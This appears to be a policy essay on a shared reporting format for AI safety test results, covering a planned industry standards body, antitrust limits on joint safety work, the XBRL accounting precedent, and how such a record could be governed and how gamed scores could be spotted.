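Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new organisation that could maintain a common record. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the plan with the other two companies, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

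The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, lists its proposed tasks:

- supporting third-party tests before developers release a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out promises they have already made
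- accrediting independent auditors

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from the law, which requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor under the present plan. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers are also undecided.

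The companies first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. The working group has yet to decide whether SAFA should run tests itself or how to divide that work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Membership is also open, though Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of assessments.

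Choosing the people will also be delicate, because advisers may have conflicts of interest. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. If she joined, and METR applied to SAFA for accreditation as an auditor, SAFA would be assessing an organization run by one of its advisers.

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could shut competitors, especially open-model developers, out of standard setting. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to report failed checks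 and a duty to fix the problems.

These criticisms apply more to SAFA as a regulator than as the maintainer of a file format. The Internet Engineering Task Force maintains IP without the power to fine anyone who ignores the standard. But a voluntary body cannot make a developer report poor results, so buyers or the law would still need to require reporting.

In December the White House put some pressure on a different group of companies. Government and company leaders set deadlines for four goals in what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as a nonbinding accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force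 sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six. The three arrangements overlap only in part:

| Companies | Forum agreement | White House accord | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Founders |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not expected in first round |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Not among the six | Undecided |
| Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns the former xAI) | No | Yes | Undecided |
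| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No | Not among the six | Undecided |

The auditors could help a common record spread by agreeing to use it for their findings, or SAFA could make its use a condition of accreditation. Either would give developers an immediate reason to write translators. If each company's auditor invents its own form instead, there could soon be six more forms.

### Antitrust law and joint safety work

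Competitors that adopt common rules also have to consider antitrust law. American courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of their case rests on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government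 for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on common safety requirements. Both can be right, because antitrust law treats different kinds of cooperation differently:

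| What competitors do together | Effect on competition | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results for released models in a common form | Customers can compare products | Low |
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Each can fix its product sooner | Low if they share only what the fix requires |
| Privately exchange results for unreleased models | Each learns how far its rivals have got | Higher, because this could help them coordinate |
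| Agree not to release models above a certain score | Customers wait longer for better models | High |
| Agree on release dates | Companies stop racing to release first | High, even if the motive is safety |

A common record belongs mainly in the first row, but publishing results too early could move it to the third. Suppose Alder files a virology result for alder-6 four months before release. Its rival Birch can see the model's name, the date and a large jump in ability, and might delay or hurry its own launch. Alder could avoid this by sending early results only to an evaluator or regulator and publishing them at release. The perplexity limit that OpenAI's leaders proposed belongs in the fourth row, although a perplexity score alone is just another field in the record.

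Few antitrust specialists seem to want a special exemption from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate releases needed special protection. The most common answer rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they describe. These are selected answers from an expert panel. The question was also about slowing down, so sharing test results should be easier to defend.

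One expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who jointly delayed their models for safety might meet the same objection, but publishing test results gives customers more information for choosing between developers.

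Officials have been suspicious of AI companies' request for antitrust protection. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the bid a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

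Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the Justice Department and FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The sponsors of a common record could request a review letter that covers its public fields and rules for early results, but not limits on development.

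### What happened with XBRL

Company accounts are a useful precedent for a compulsory common format. In 2009 the SEC began requiring American public companies to file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) as well as in ordinary text. The requirement applied to the largest companies first and to the rest by 2011. Companies tag each number using a shared dictionary, so a program can find revenue, for example, in any company's accounts. They can keep their own accounting software and export the tagged file, just as Alder could keep its private harness.

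The mandate produced near-universal adoption, but the data still contained errors. In *Does It Add Up?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010) checked the arithmetic in the first round of filings and found errors in a quarter of them. Many came from confusion over plus and minus signs. For example, a company might enter a cost as a negative number although the tag already marked it as something to subtract. Safety records could easily contain the same kind of error if a translator mixed up whether a higher or lower score is better.

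Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013), in *XBRL Mandate*, counted 4,260 errors in 4,532 filings and found that a company made fewer errors per filing the more times it had filed. The SEC also limited companies' liability for honest mistakes during their first two years. A safety regulator could do the same for translation errors while still punishing deliberate falsehoods.

Custom tags were a more lasting problem. A company can create its own tag if the dictionary has none that fits, but a program then cannot compare that item across companies. Debreceny and colleagues (2011), in *Flex or Break?*, examined a sample of custom tags from early filings and judged 40% unnecessary because the dictionary already had a tag with the same meaning. SEC staff reported in 2014 that large companies were using fewer custom tags over time but smaller ones were not.

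The European Union's version of the format requires companies to link each custom tag in their main financial statements to the closest broader tag in the standard dictionary. This is better than banning custom tags, since some companies do have unusual items to report. Under the same rule, if Birch invented a field called "mitigations", it would have to link that field to the standard one for safeguards, and a program could at least match it with Alder's.

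XBRL also had the advantage that American companies followed shared accounting rules, and had outside auditors check their accounts, long before the SEC required tags. AI developers have no equivalent rules for elicitation or grading. A mandate for common records could therefore produce consistently formatted results that are still hard to compare, and error rates would probably be higher than they were with XBRL.

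### Who should maintain the record

Somebody has to fix unclear fields, add new ones and remove those that no longer help. There are at least four candidates:

| Maintainer | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A research community, such as the one behind Every Eval Ever | Already has a working format | Leading developers may ignore it |
| SAFA | Its founders would probably use their own format | They could choose fields that flatter their models |
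| The Commerce Department's testing centre | Could tie the format to government tests | Political pressure |
| A separate body with seats for developers, evaluators and regulators | No group could change the format alone | Slow decisions and uncertain funding |

Political pressure is a real danger. In November 2026, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

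Companies can also use an industry vote to block a rival product. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that an American fire safety association might approve cheaper plastic conduit. They recruited people to join the association and vote against it, and won by 394 votes to 390. The maker of the plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the steel makers' campaign was not immune from antitrust liability. SAFA's founders would be in a similar position if they voted on a field that open-model developers could not fill in.

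The separate body therefore seems the best choice, provided developers cannot outvote everyone else. It could start from Every Eval Ever's format and adapt a rule from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a specification can reach its highest grade. A new safety field would become standard only after two developers with different harnesses had filled it in and an outside reader had used the results. This would catch useful-sounding fields that developers interpret differently.

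### Retiring versions and tests

Each version of the reporting layer needs an end date. IPv6 was first specified in 1995 to replace IPv4, but many connections still use IPv4 three decades later. The accounting dictionary behind XBRL changes every year, and the SEC generally accepts only the latest two editions for new filings. The same rule would suit safety records because it would give developers time to update their translators without requiring readers to support more than two current versions. Old records should stay valid, as they do in Every Eval Ever.

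A field whose meaning changes should get a new name. Suppose "attempts" first means the number a tester allowed and later means the number the model used. If a model was allowed ten attempts and succeeded on the second, its recorded value would change from 10 to 2, and a reader might conclude that testers had become less thorough.

Even a well-kept record can encourage bad behaviour if a score in it becomes a target. English ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" times to make late responses appear on time. An AI developer has subtler options, such as training on questions that resemble the test or choosing a grader that is stricter about what counts as a success.

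The maintainer can make it harder to manipulate results by leaving pass marks out of the required fields, but regulators and customers will set their own. A large collection of common records would at least make some manipulation visible. Suppose a regulator allows at most 4 successful break-ins out of 100, and 40 records each show between 0 and 9. If the results were spread evenly, about four records would show each number. If 13 records showed exactly 4 and none showed 5, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the graders and repeat some of the tests.

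Tests also become less informative as developers learn to train for them. Secret holdout questions like SecureBio's can show when this has happened. When the maintainer replaces a test, it should ask evaluators to run the old and new versions on the same few models. Readers could then see how much of a change in scores comes from the new questions, although this comparison would not give an exact conversion for other models.
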